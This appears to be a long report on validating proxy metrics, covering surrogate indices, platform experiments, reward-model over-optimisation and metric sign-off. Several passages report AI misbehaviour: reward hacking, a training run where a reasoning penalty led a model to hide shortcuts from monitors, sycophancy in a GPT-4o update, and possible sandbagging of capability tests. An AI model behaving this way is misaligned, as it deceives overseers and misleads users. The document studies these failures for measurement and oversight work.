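where a hat marks an estimate. Running larger tests also shrinks the errors, and a statistician can estimate their size and subtract it. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) goes further and uses a company's past tests to build a weighted combination of several proxies.

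### The surrogate index

Many organisations have no such collection of experiments, but they do have records of people whose long-term outcomes they know. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine those records with one short experiment. The *surrogate index* is the outcome that the records predict for somebody with given short-term results $s$ and background characteristics $x$:

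$$\mu(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

The researcher calculates $\mu$ for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages. With simple random assignment, the estimated long-term effect is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1} \mu(S_i, X_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,W_i=0} \mu(S_i, X_i)$$

where $n_1$ people got the treatment and $n_0$ did not. This estimate is right on average under three assumptions:

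- *Unconfoundedness*: among people with the same background, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would have fared. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy*: in the experiment, $W$ is independent of $Y$ given $S$ and $X$, which is Prentice's fourth criterion with background characteristics added.
- *Comparability*: people with the same $S$ and $X$ have the same distribution of outcomes in the records as in the experiment.

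Based on the support company's records, the chance of a solution is 80% for closed conversations and 90% for the rest. For the new version, the index predicts $7{,}000 \times 0.80 + 3{,}000 \times 0.90 = 8{,}300$ solved problems, 100 fewer than for the old version. The index correctly predicts a decline but misses 840 of the 940 lost solutions, because it is calculated as if the new version's closures were as good as the old ones.

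Using several short-term measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a shop that judges adverts by clicks. If its past adverts were informative, clicks and purchases were correlated. A clickbait advert attracts clicks but not purchases, so clicks alone would overstate its effect on sales. Adding the time visitors spend on the site should reduce the error.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training programme for welfare recipients in California. A trial in Riverside had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results and predicted them from early employment, earnings and benefits, using records of 13,725 people in three other places.

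| Estimate of the effect on employment | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Measured over nine years | 6.4 |
| Index using the first three months | 1.1 |
| Index using the first 18 months | 6.1 |
| Plain average of the first 18 months | 11.7 |

The plain average was almost twice the true effect because, unlike the index, it did not allow for the benefit fading. The team knew the answer when it singled out 18 months, which may have influenced the choice, but the index stays between 6.4 and 6.5 points with anything from three to six years of data. A stronger reservation is that the other three places ran versions of the same programme, which makes comparability easier to satisfy than usual.

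Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated the exercise on nine trials in developing countries that had run for five to 20 years. On average, the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the surveys missed some of the ways the treatments affected the outcome. Its standard errors were about half those of the direct estimates. A better prediction model did not reduce the bias. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound. That seems too generous for a single decision, because an index that underestimates effects on average can still overestimate them in a particular case.

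The records and the short experiment aren't enough to test the assumptions, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy might fail by any amount and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are compatible with any effect. They recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in particular fields. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses hidden common causes but needs its own assumptions.

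### What large platforms have found

Sigerson and colleagues' August 2026 paper is the broadest account of industry practice. It grew out of a workshop of 26 people from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. Microsoft had reported in 2012 that it could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

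The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more adverts could more than double between two months and a year.

The exceptions mostly involve prices, aggressive charging in games, and the quality of what users see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
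|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Higher than the control group after a year |
| Facebook removes quality checks from its ranking for some users | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovers and rises after three months |

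In another case, Microsoft's Bing deliberately gave some users worse search results. Those users put more effort into rewording their searches, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A team counting searches might have mistaken the extra rewording for success.

The general rule is therefore least reassuring for AI assistants, because a new model changes the quality of the answers. The rule also has limited support, because platforms run few long experiments and, as the workshop's participants acknowledged, systematic published evidence is scarce.

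In one of the larger published checks, Netflix's *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared decisions based on two weeks of data with decisions based on two months. The index predicted each outcome from that outcome's early values. The two sets of decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the changes Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% also qualified for launch on the two-month results. The index identified 65% of all the changes that qualified on those results.

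The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month decisions about 90% of the time. *PROXIMA* (2026), which proposes a way to find groups of users for whom a proxy fails, reports that there were 1,098 test arms, or versions compared with a control. If all three percentages describe the same decisions, about 105 arms deserved a launch. Following the index would have meant launching 68 of them, missing 37 and launching 18 others by mistake. Two months is also a short period for a company that wants to keep subscribers for years.

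Sometimes a company can observe the goal but can't measure small effects on it. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) studied 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms, in which the goal was plays and the proxy was clicks. About 60% of the arms had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. The effects on clicks and plays were closely related. Splitting each test's users into halves barely changed the slope of that relationship, so shared noise was not producing it.

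Chou proposes basing the decision on a weighted average of the effects on clicks and plays, with the weights depending on the size of the test. With fewer than about two million people per arm, the best rule used clicks alone. The weight on plays rose to 48% at five million per arm and about 90% at 25 million.

The weight shifts towards plays because a larger test measures the effect on them more precisely, and plays are what the company wants. Chou also simulated changes that had no effect on the goal, and found that relying on an imperfect proxy alone produces more false alarms as tests grow. If the true effects on the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, the simulation's settings imply that a team judging by the proxy alone would launch 28% of these useless changes with 1,000 people per arm and 45% with 20,000, compared with an intended error rate of 5%. The rate rises because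 a larger test detects effects on the proxy more reliably, even when the change has no effect on the goal.

### Trials of AI tools

Randomised trials have also shown that AI tools can improve an easy measure without improving the goal. In a 2023 trial by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. An ordinary chat version raised practice scores by 48%, and a version designed to give hints raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chat version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the hint version did about as well as those who had practised without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

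Testing a model alone can be just as misleading. A team at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Language models from 2024, tested alone, identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people without them. Newer models may help people more, but only another trial with people can show whether they do.

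Users' own impressions are a third easy measure. In early 2025, the AI evaluator METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI tools on each of their tasks. The programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer.

A proxy metric can also make a good change look useless. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes an early web search competition in which several teams concluded that links between pages did not help rank them. Links are very useful in real web search, but the competition's tasks were unlike what people search for. When a change fails a test, a team should therefore check the measure as well as the change.

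In May 2026, a group of researchers published 33 guidelines for such trials, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). They warn that speed is a tempting outcome because AI can improve it without improving anyone's skill, and they describe a sound trial of a badly chosen outcome as "a credible answer to the wrong question". Several of the guidelines concern the choice of outcome:

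- Choose one main outcome before the trial, or a combination with justified weights, and match it to the decision that the trial will inform.
- Pilot the measure, compare it with expert judgment, and check that scores don't bunch at the top or bottom.
- Score work done with and without AI by the same rules, and don't change the rules halfway.
- Record time and effort, so that readers can see whether people traded quality for speed.
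- Look for harms such as lost skills and over-reliance in both groups, and report them even when they are not statistically significant.

The first item prevents a team from measuring ten things and reporting only the best result. The last item is just as important, since a trial of AI tutoring would have missed the damage if it had measured only practice scores. The researchers have not yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better trials.

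### Few experiments, long delays and new kinds of change

To learn a surrogate index from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and usually many more. Its long experiments also tend to be those with moderate effects, because teams stop tests with terrible early results and quickly launch changes with excellent ones. As Sigerson and colleagues note, this leaves little evidence on whether a proxy works as well for harmful changes as for helpful ones. A company with too few long experiments to learn a good index can still use them to detect a bad proxy.

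Delay is a particular problem for AI. A company that waits a year to see whether customers stay may have replaced its AI assistant several times. The result would then apply to a system that no longer exists, or to a mixture of versions if the company kept updating the assistant during the test. Shorter tests reduce this problem, but they over-represent frequent users and miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test.

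A proxy is hardest to validate for a new kind of change, because past experiments validate it only for changes that work in similar ways. Tests of notifications, for example, may provide little evidence about a new ranking system. One workshop participant described a company that finds a correlation between activity on day seven and activity on day 60. Its staff then send notifications every seven days, which raises day-seven activity but breaks the correlation.

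People can also overgeneralize from evidence that a proxy failed. CAST's patients had all survived heart attacks, but according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors applied its conclusion to people with other kinds of heart disease, often beyond what the trial could support.

The support company can't know in advance whether closures under a new model will resemble closures in its old tests, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". The company can run one by keeping a random 5% of customers, about 500 conversations a week, on the old version for six months after a release and checking samples from both groups by hand. This lets it compare the metric with the goal for the change it actually made, though customers kept on the old version lose out during that time if the new one is better.

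## Testing whether the metric survives optimisation

The support company's long experiment compares two existing versions of its assistant. Training a new version on the metric is a harder test. If the company rewards the assistant whenever a customer stays away for seven days, the training algorithm will try many ways of replying and reinforce those that keep more customers away. Some of these replies will be ones no earlier version gave, so the company's phone calls can't have covered them.

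Dell and Rambachan (2026) warn economists in *Construct Validity* that AI may worsen problems of this kind, familiar from Goodhart's law, by making some measures cheap to use in real time and on a large scale.

### Choosing the highest score

A metric can disappoint even if nobody cheats. Suppose a system writes several draft replies and a scoring program picks one. Let each draft's score $S$ be its true value $V$ plus an error $\epsilon$, where $V$ and $\epsilon$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of a draft with score $s$ is

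$$E[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(\epsilon)} = \frac{s}{2}$$

A draft that scores 3 is therefore worth 1.5 on average, because half of its score comes from quality and half from luck. This is fairly harmless, since a draft that scores 4 is still better on average than one that scores 3.

That reassurance depends on the error being normal. Suppose instead that the program is accurate on 99% of drafts, with an error variance of 0.25, but goes badly wrong on the other 1%, with an error variance of about 75. The overall error variance is still 1, and the correlation between score and value is still 0.71. The expected values are very different:

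| Score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

At a score of 3, the program with rare large errors is the better guide to a draft's true value. At 5 and above, nearly every draft has its score because of one of those errors, and its true value is close to average. Only about one draft in 350 scores above 5, so a random check of 200 drafts would probably include none of them. But a system that writes 1,000 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score will almost always keep a draft that the program scored wrongly.

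This roughly imitates a *heavy-tailed* error, which produces extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does. With a truly heavy-tailed error, the expected value falls back towards the average as the score keeps rising. A correlation measured on ordinary cases can't reveal this, because it mostly reflects the middle of the range.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers of chat assistants have this problem when they use a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimise for such a score before the answers get worse.

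The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

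They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. To measure the amount of optimisation, the researchers used

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ expresses how far the optimised system's answers, $\pi$, have moved from the original system's, $\pi_{\text{init}}$. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the original system's average gold score set to zero, the gold score followed the curve

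$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. The slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, so the gold score peaks there, at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve gives:

| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
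| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Beyond 147 answers, having more to choose from makes the selected answer worse, while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, where it predicted the gold score well. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fit best was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

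Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspected this result was sensitive to their settings.

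If the proxies' errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. Since it declined instead, the proxies must have had a different kind of error or failed in some other way, for instance because optimisation led to answers unlike any in their training data.

The experiment is limited because it measured quality with a gold model rather than with human judgements. An answer that both models scored too highly would have counted as a success, so human preference could start to fall earlier than the gold model's scores did.

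Later work has extended the result to other methods and larger models. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the goal. Longer answers can score higher without being better, but correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

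*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance grew roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence. Once $K$ passes $\log M$ (give or take a constant factor), further optimisation gains nothing without more data. The logarithm makes that data expensive. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation means squaring the number of comparisons, say from 10,000 to 100 million, and performance then rises by only 41%. This formula levels off where the 2022 curve turns down, because it describes the best that any method could achieve with the data. A careless method can still do worse.

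### When the system ends up worse than it started

*Reward hacking* loosely means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) gives a precise definition, which starts from a *reference policy*, the system's behaviour before optimisation. The proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the situations and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

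The definition explains how a metric can pass its validity checks and still be dangerous. In one example, a driving policy learned to stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. Human drivers hardly ever do that, so a correlation measured on human driving is almost no evidence of whether the proxy is right when a car stops there.

Some over-optimisation doesn't count as reward hacking under this definition. On the invented curve above, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a gold score of 0.66, which is worse than choosing from 147 but better than not choosing at all. A team that checked only for reward hacking could therefore optimise well past its best version without noticing.

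Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let $\Delta$ be the rise in true reward and $\tilde\Delta$ the rise in the proxy, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

$$\Delta \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is another measure of how far behaviour has moved. It grows very quickly when the new policy often does things that the reference policy rarely did.

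Among the 6,000 customers whose conversations the support company's assistant closed, staying away for seven days has a correlation of 0.56 with having the problem solved. Even if training raised the share who stay away from 83% to 100%, the theorem would guarantee more solved problems only if $\chi^2$ stayed below 0.29. $\chi^2$ would exceed that limit if a single type of reply grew from 1% of conversations to 7%. Exceeding the limit wouldn't mean that training did harm, because the theorem covers the worst case, but the correlation alone would no longer assure the company that more problems were being solved.

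The same reasoning suggests a remedy: penalising the system for moving away from the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength of Laidlaw and colleagues' proposed penalty as $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation. At a correlation of $r = 0.56$ the square root is 0.83, and at 0.95 it is still 0.31. The penalty discourages good new behaviour as well as bad, so a team that wants a much better assistant can't rely on it alone.

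### Raising the pressure in steps

A team can look for the peak directly:

1. Choose an independent measure of the goal and keep it out of training. Nobody should use it to reward the system or to filter its training data.
2. Write down a stopping rule before seeing any results.
3. Raise the amount of optimisation in steps, and go further than the release will need. Best-of-$n$ selection is a cheap way to start because it requires no further training.
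4. At each step, measure both the metric and the goal on fresh cases.
5. Search for cases with a high score and a low value. Read the highest-scoring cases, look for behaviour that has become much more common, and ask people to earn a high score with a useless answer.

Suppose the support company trains a reward model to predict whether a customer will stay away, then lets it choose among drafts. The company phones 600 customers at each step. These are invented results:

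| Drafts per reply | Predicted to stay away | Problem solved, by phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 80% |
| 4 | 88% | 83% |
| 16 | 92% | 85% |
| 64 | 95% | 82% |
| 256 | 97% | 74% |

The company's rule is to stop when the share of solved problems falls at least five points below the best result so far. The drop from 85% to 82% could easily be chance, because the difference between two samples of this size is uncertain by about four points either way. The drop to 74% is too large to be chance, so the company stops at 256 drafts and goes back to 16.

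The 85% is probably a little too high. The company picked the best of five noisy results, so it selected partly for noise, as the scoring program did with drafts. It should phone a new sample of customers before quoting the figure.

Reading individual cases can expose a problem long before the averages do. If 2% of replies tell customers to wait ten working days for a refund that isn't coming, the share of solved problems falls by at most two points, and 600 calls would probably not reveal the drop. But customers who are waiting don't write back, so those replies would get some of the highest scores, and anyone who read the hundred highest-scoring replies would see them.

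The company can't infer a safe amount of reinforcement learning from a safe number of drafts. Gao and colleagues found that, for the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, measured in KL divergence, than choosing the best of several drafts did. The relationship between the proxy score and the gold score was more similar across the two methods, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. The company should therefore save copies of the assistant during training and repeat the phone survey on several of them.

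The survey also becomes less reliable with use, because a company that changes its training after every disappointing result is gradually optimising for the survey as well. The company can keep one set of calls for development and another for the release decision. The people who judge the answers also need more than the transcript, since an assistant can learn to write transcripts that look like solutions.

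### A penalty on written reasoning

A developer can optimise a measure by accident. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use this reasoning as a proxy for what the models do, and read it for signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass a program's tests without doing the task.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used related terms, fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that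 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The comparison does not establish that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since ordinary training can also teach a model to take them. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

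The accident shows that developers who decide to keep a measure out of training also need to trace what information reaches the training process. Google could detect the problem because it had a second source of evidence, the solutions themselves.

### Perplexity as a limit

The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity concerns an unusual incentive to make a model's pretraining loss look high. Developers have always tried to lower this loss, but if they agreed to stop when it fell below a certain level, they would have a reason to overstate it.

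Pachocki wants a measure that can warn of capabilities nobody has thought to test for. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which the proposed limits would rest on "perplexity and other measurements". One condition for going past a limit could be a successor to monitors that read a model's reasoning.

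Models may soon reach that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate, but less than five months at the newer one.

Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, says that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have similar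 losses, despite being almost three years apart.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could avoid the limit with almost no sacrifice by changing its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the final model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or practice tasks, and has some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

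Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. As Davidmanheim notes, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole text, for a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the text into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference and an easy way to game the limit by using longer tokens.

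Dividing by characters would not remove the effect of training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the relationship between a model's losses on different datasets depends mainly on its pretraining data and how it splits text, and much less on its size or design. OpenAI measured its losses on its own code. A company that trained on different material could rank differently on that code than on scientific papers, for example, so a shared limit would need several sets of unseen text that no participating company controls.

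Both sides would combine loss with other measures, but they disagree about how much a limit on loss would limit capability. An experiment could help to settle this. Developers could take base models with different losses, give each one increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, and test the capabilities that worry them. A limit on loss would also limit capability if the results level off at a height that depends on the loss, but not if they keep climbing. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 started from roughly the same loss and scored 127, 142.5 and 149. The smaller second gain is consistent with levelling off, but three models from one company can't establish it.

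An experiment could also test whether developers can game the limit. One team would try to raise a model's reported loss without making the model less capable, and auditors who didn't know which models the team had altered would try to identify them. OpenAI's historical data can't replace this test, because they come from a period when developers had nothing to gain from a high loss. Kaplan's additional measures need to be tested in the same way, since a company could also train a model to do badly on capability tests.

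On the evidence so far, Kaplan is right that loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss put GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order even though nobody was trying to game it. It could still work as an early warning, because developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning. If the loss were below an agreed level, the developer would have to test the model more closely during the rest of training.

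## Signing off the metric, and when to withdraw approval

The support company now knows that its metric is useful when the assistant chooses among 16 drafts of each reply, but harmful when it chooses among 256. Someone still has to decide whether the company may use the metric, for what, and for how long. A *sign-off* is a named person's record of that decision, with the evidence and conditions. The company has much better evidence than it had at the review before funding, but also a finished product and a launch date that people don't want to miss.

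### Who signs what

A sign-off needs people in four roles:

- The *owner* proposes the metric, states its intended use and supplies the test results.
- The *validator* tries to show that the metric is wrong for that use.
- The *approver* decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and has the authority to stop the system.
- *Representatives* of the people the system affects explain what its errors would cost them, and can add objections that nobody else may edit.

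The owner must not validate the metric, because people who have built something tend to stop looking for faults once it passes. The owner shouldn't approve it either, since they get the credit for a launch while customers suffer from the errors.

The validator uses evidence to determine whether the metric overstates the number of solved problems, and the approver decides whether the overstatement is acceptable given the company's priorities. These roles should be separate because someone who held both could soften the finding to suit the decision. Customer representatives shouldn't also be approvers, because the company could then answer complaints by pointing to the customer panel's signature, even though the panel could neither run the tests nor stop the launch.

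A company with six employees can't fill all these roles separately. It should at least have different people as owner and validator, for example by paying an outside statistician for a few days' work.

A larger company also needs someone to keep track of its metrics. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend appointing a *steward*, a senior executive who maintains a list of every algorithm the organisation uses or is developing. The steward runs recurring audits with a diverse committee that includes outsiders, and the organisation suspends or stops using any biased algorithm that can't be repaired. At one health plan that worked with Obermeyer's team, a committee of care providers, employers, policymakers and patients wrote a framework for people to consult when using or buying algorithms. In the support company, the steward's list would include each metric's permitted uses and expiry date.

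### A completed record

Here is what the support company's record might look like, with invented results:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Customers get their problems solved |
| Metric | Share of the assistant's conversations with no follow-up from the customer within seven days |
| Permitted use | Choosing among up to 16 drafts of each reply; weekly monitoring |
| Uses not permitted | Reinforcement learning; comparing versions without phone calls; deciding how many support staff to cut |
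| Evidence for | Of 600 customers who stayed away, 546 (91%) had their problem solved (threshold 90%). The log matched 291 of 300 follow-ups (97%, threshold 95%). In a fresh sample of 600 customers with 16 drafts per reply, 504 (84%) had their problem solved, compared with 480 (80%) with one draft |
| Evidence against | Of 200 customers who returned, only 140 (70%) had the same problem (threshold 80%) |
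| Known gaps | The improvement from 80% to 84% is uncertain by about four points either way. The metric leaves out conversations that staff handle. Few of the customers who answered the phone spoke Polish |
| Dissent | Support staff: the metric rewards an assistant that talks customers out of reaching a person. Customer panel: the launch should wait for more calls to Polish speakers |
| Approver's reply | I accept the staff's objection and have added a condition. I won't delay the launch for the panel's, but the company must call 300 Polish speakers before renewal. The failed test makes the assistant look worse than it is, which I can accept for these uses |
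| Conditions | The assistant passes anyone who asks for a person to staff. Each month, reviewers check 400 conversations, including those that staff handled. For six months, 5% of customers stay on the old version |
| Signed | 1 June, by the product manager (owner), an outside statistician (validator) and the director of customer service (approver) |
| Expiry | 1 December. Without a renewal, the assistant goes back to one draft per reply |
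| Events that trigger a new review | A new underlying model; any new use; a change to the log or to refund times; a monthly check that finds fewer than 80% of problems solved |

The record keeps the failed test because a later reader needs to know that the approver saw it. The line on uses not permitted may be the most important one in the record. Among the customers who stayed away, the share with a solved problem was 91% in the original survey and 89% (490 of 552) with 16 drafts. That fall is uncertain by about three and a half points either way, so it could exceed the four points that the company's assumption register allows. The validator therefore wouldn't support using the metric alone to compare versions.

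Each person signs a different statement. The product manager confirms that the results are complete, the statistician confirms that the tests were adequate for the permitted uses, and the director confirms that the company accepts the remaining risk.

### Setting the expiry date

A company can estimate how often to repeat the tests by comparing the cost of checking with the cost of using a metric that has gone bad. Let $K$ be the cost of a full revalidation, $\lambda$ the chance each month that something breaks the link between metric and goal, and $L$ the monthly loss until somebody notices. If the company revalidates every $T$ months and always finds the fault, a fault lasts about $T/2$ months on average. The monthly cost is then roughly

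$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{\lambda L T}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\lambda L}}$$

Suppose revalidation costs £20,000 and the monthly chance of a fault is 4%. If a bad metric leaves 450 more customers a week without a solution, and each costs £15, the loss is about £29,000 a month. The best interval between revalidations is then 5.9 months. The 4% is a guess, but the interval varies with the inverse square root of the risk, so a risk four times as high would only halve it.

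The monthly checks are meant to catch large faults sooner. If the company is still solving 84% of all problems, a sample of 400 conversations will fall below 80% by chance only about 1.5% of the time. If the true share has dropped to 76%, the sample will fall below 80% about 97% of the time.

Withdrawing approval should take fewer people than granting it. Either the statistician or the director could suspend the metric on their own, but only the director could restore it, after seeing new evidence. Before signing, the director should also watch the engineers switch the assistant back to one draft, to check that an order to stop can be carried out.

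### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced this kind of decision when it had favourable numbers but uneasy testers for an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, a tendency to please that AI researchers call *sycophancy*. A week later, OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

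OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

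Before the launch, the company had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of test questions | Generally good | No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures could not reveal sycophancy in enough detail |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was "slightly off" | The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style |

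OpenAI then had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout began on a Thursday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

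The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had added to training. A good result might therefore show only that training had raised the ratings. Ratings of individual answers are also a short-term measure. In its first statement, reproduced on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

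### A rule that would have stopped the launch

A rule such as "launch if the evaluations and the A/B test are positive" would have approved the update. Giving every tester a veto would have stopped it, but vetoes would also block many good updates. Suppose five in every 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. They would flag three bad updates and 19 good ones, and a veto would block all 22. If each flag instead led to a three-day investigation, the company would spend 66 days investigating and could still release the good ones.

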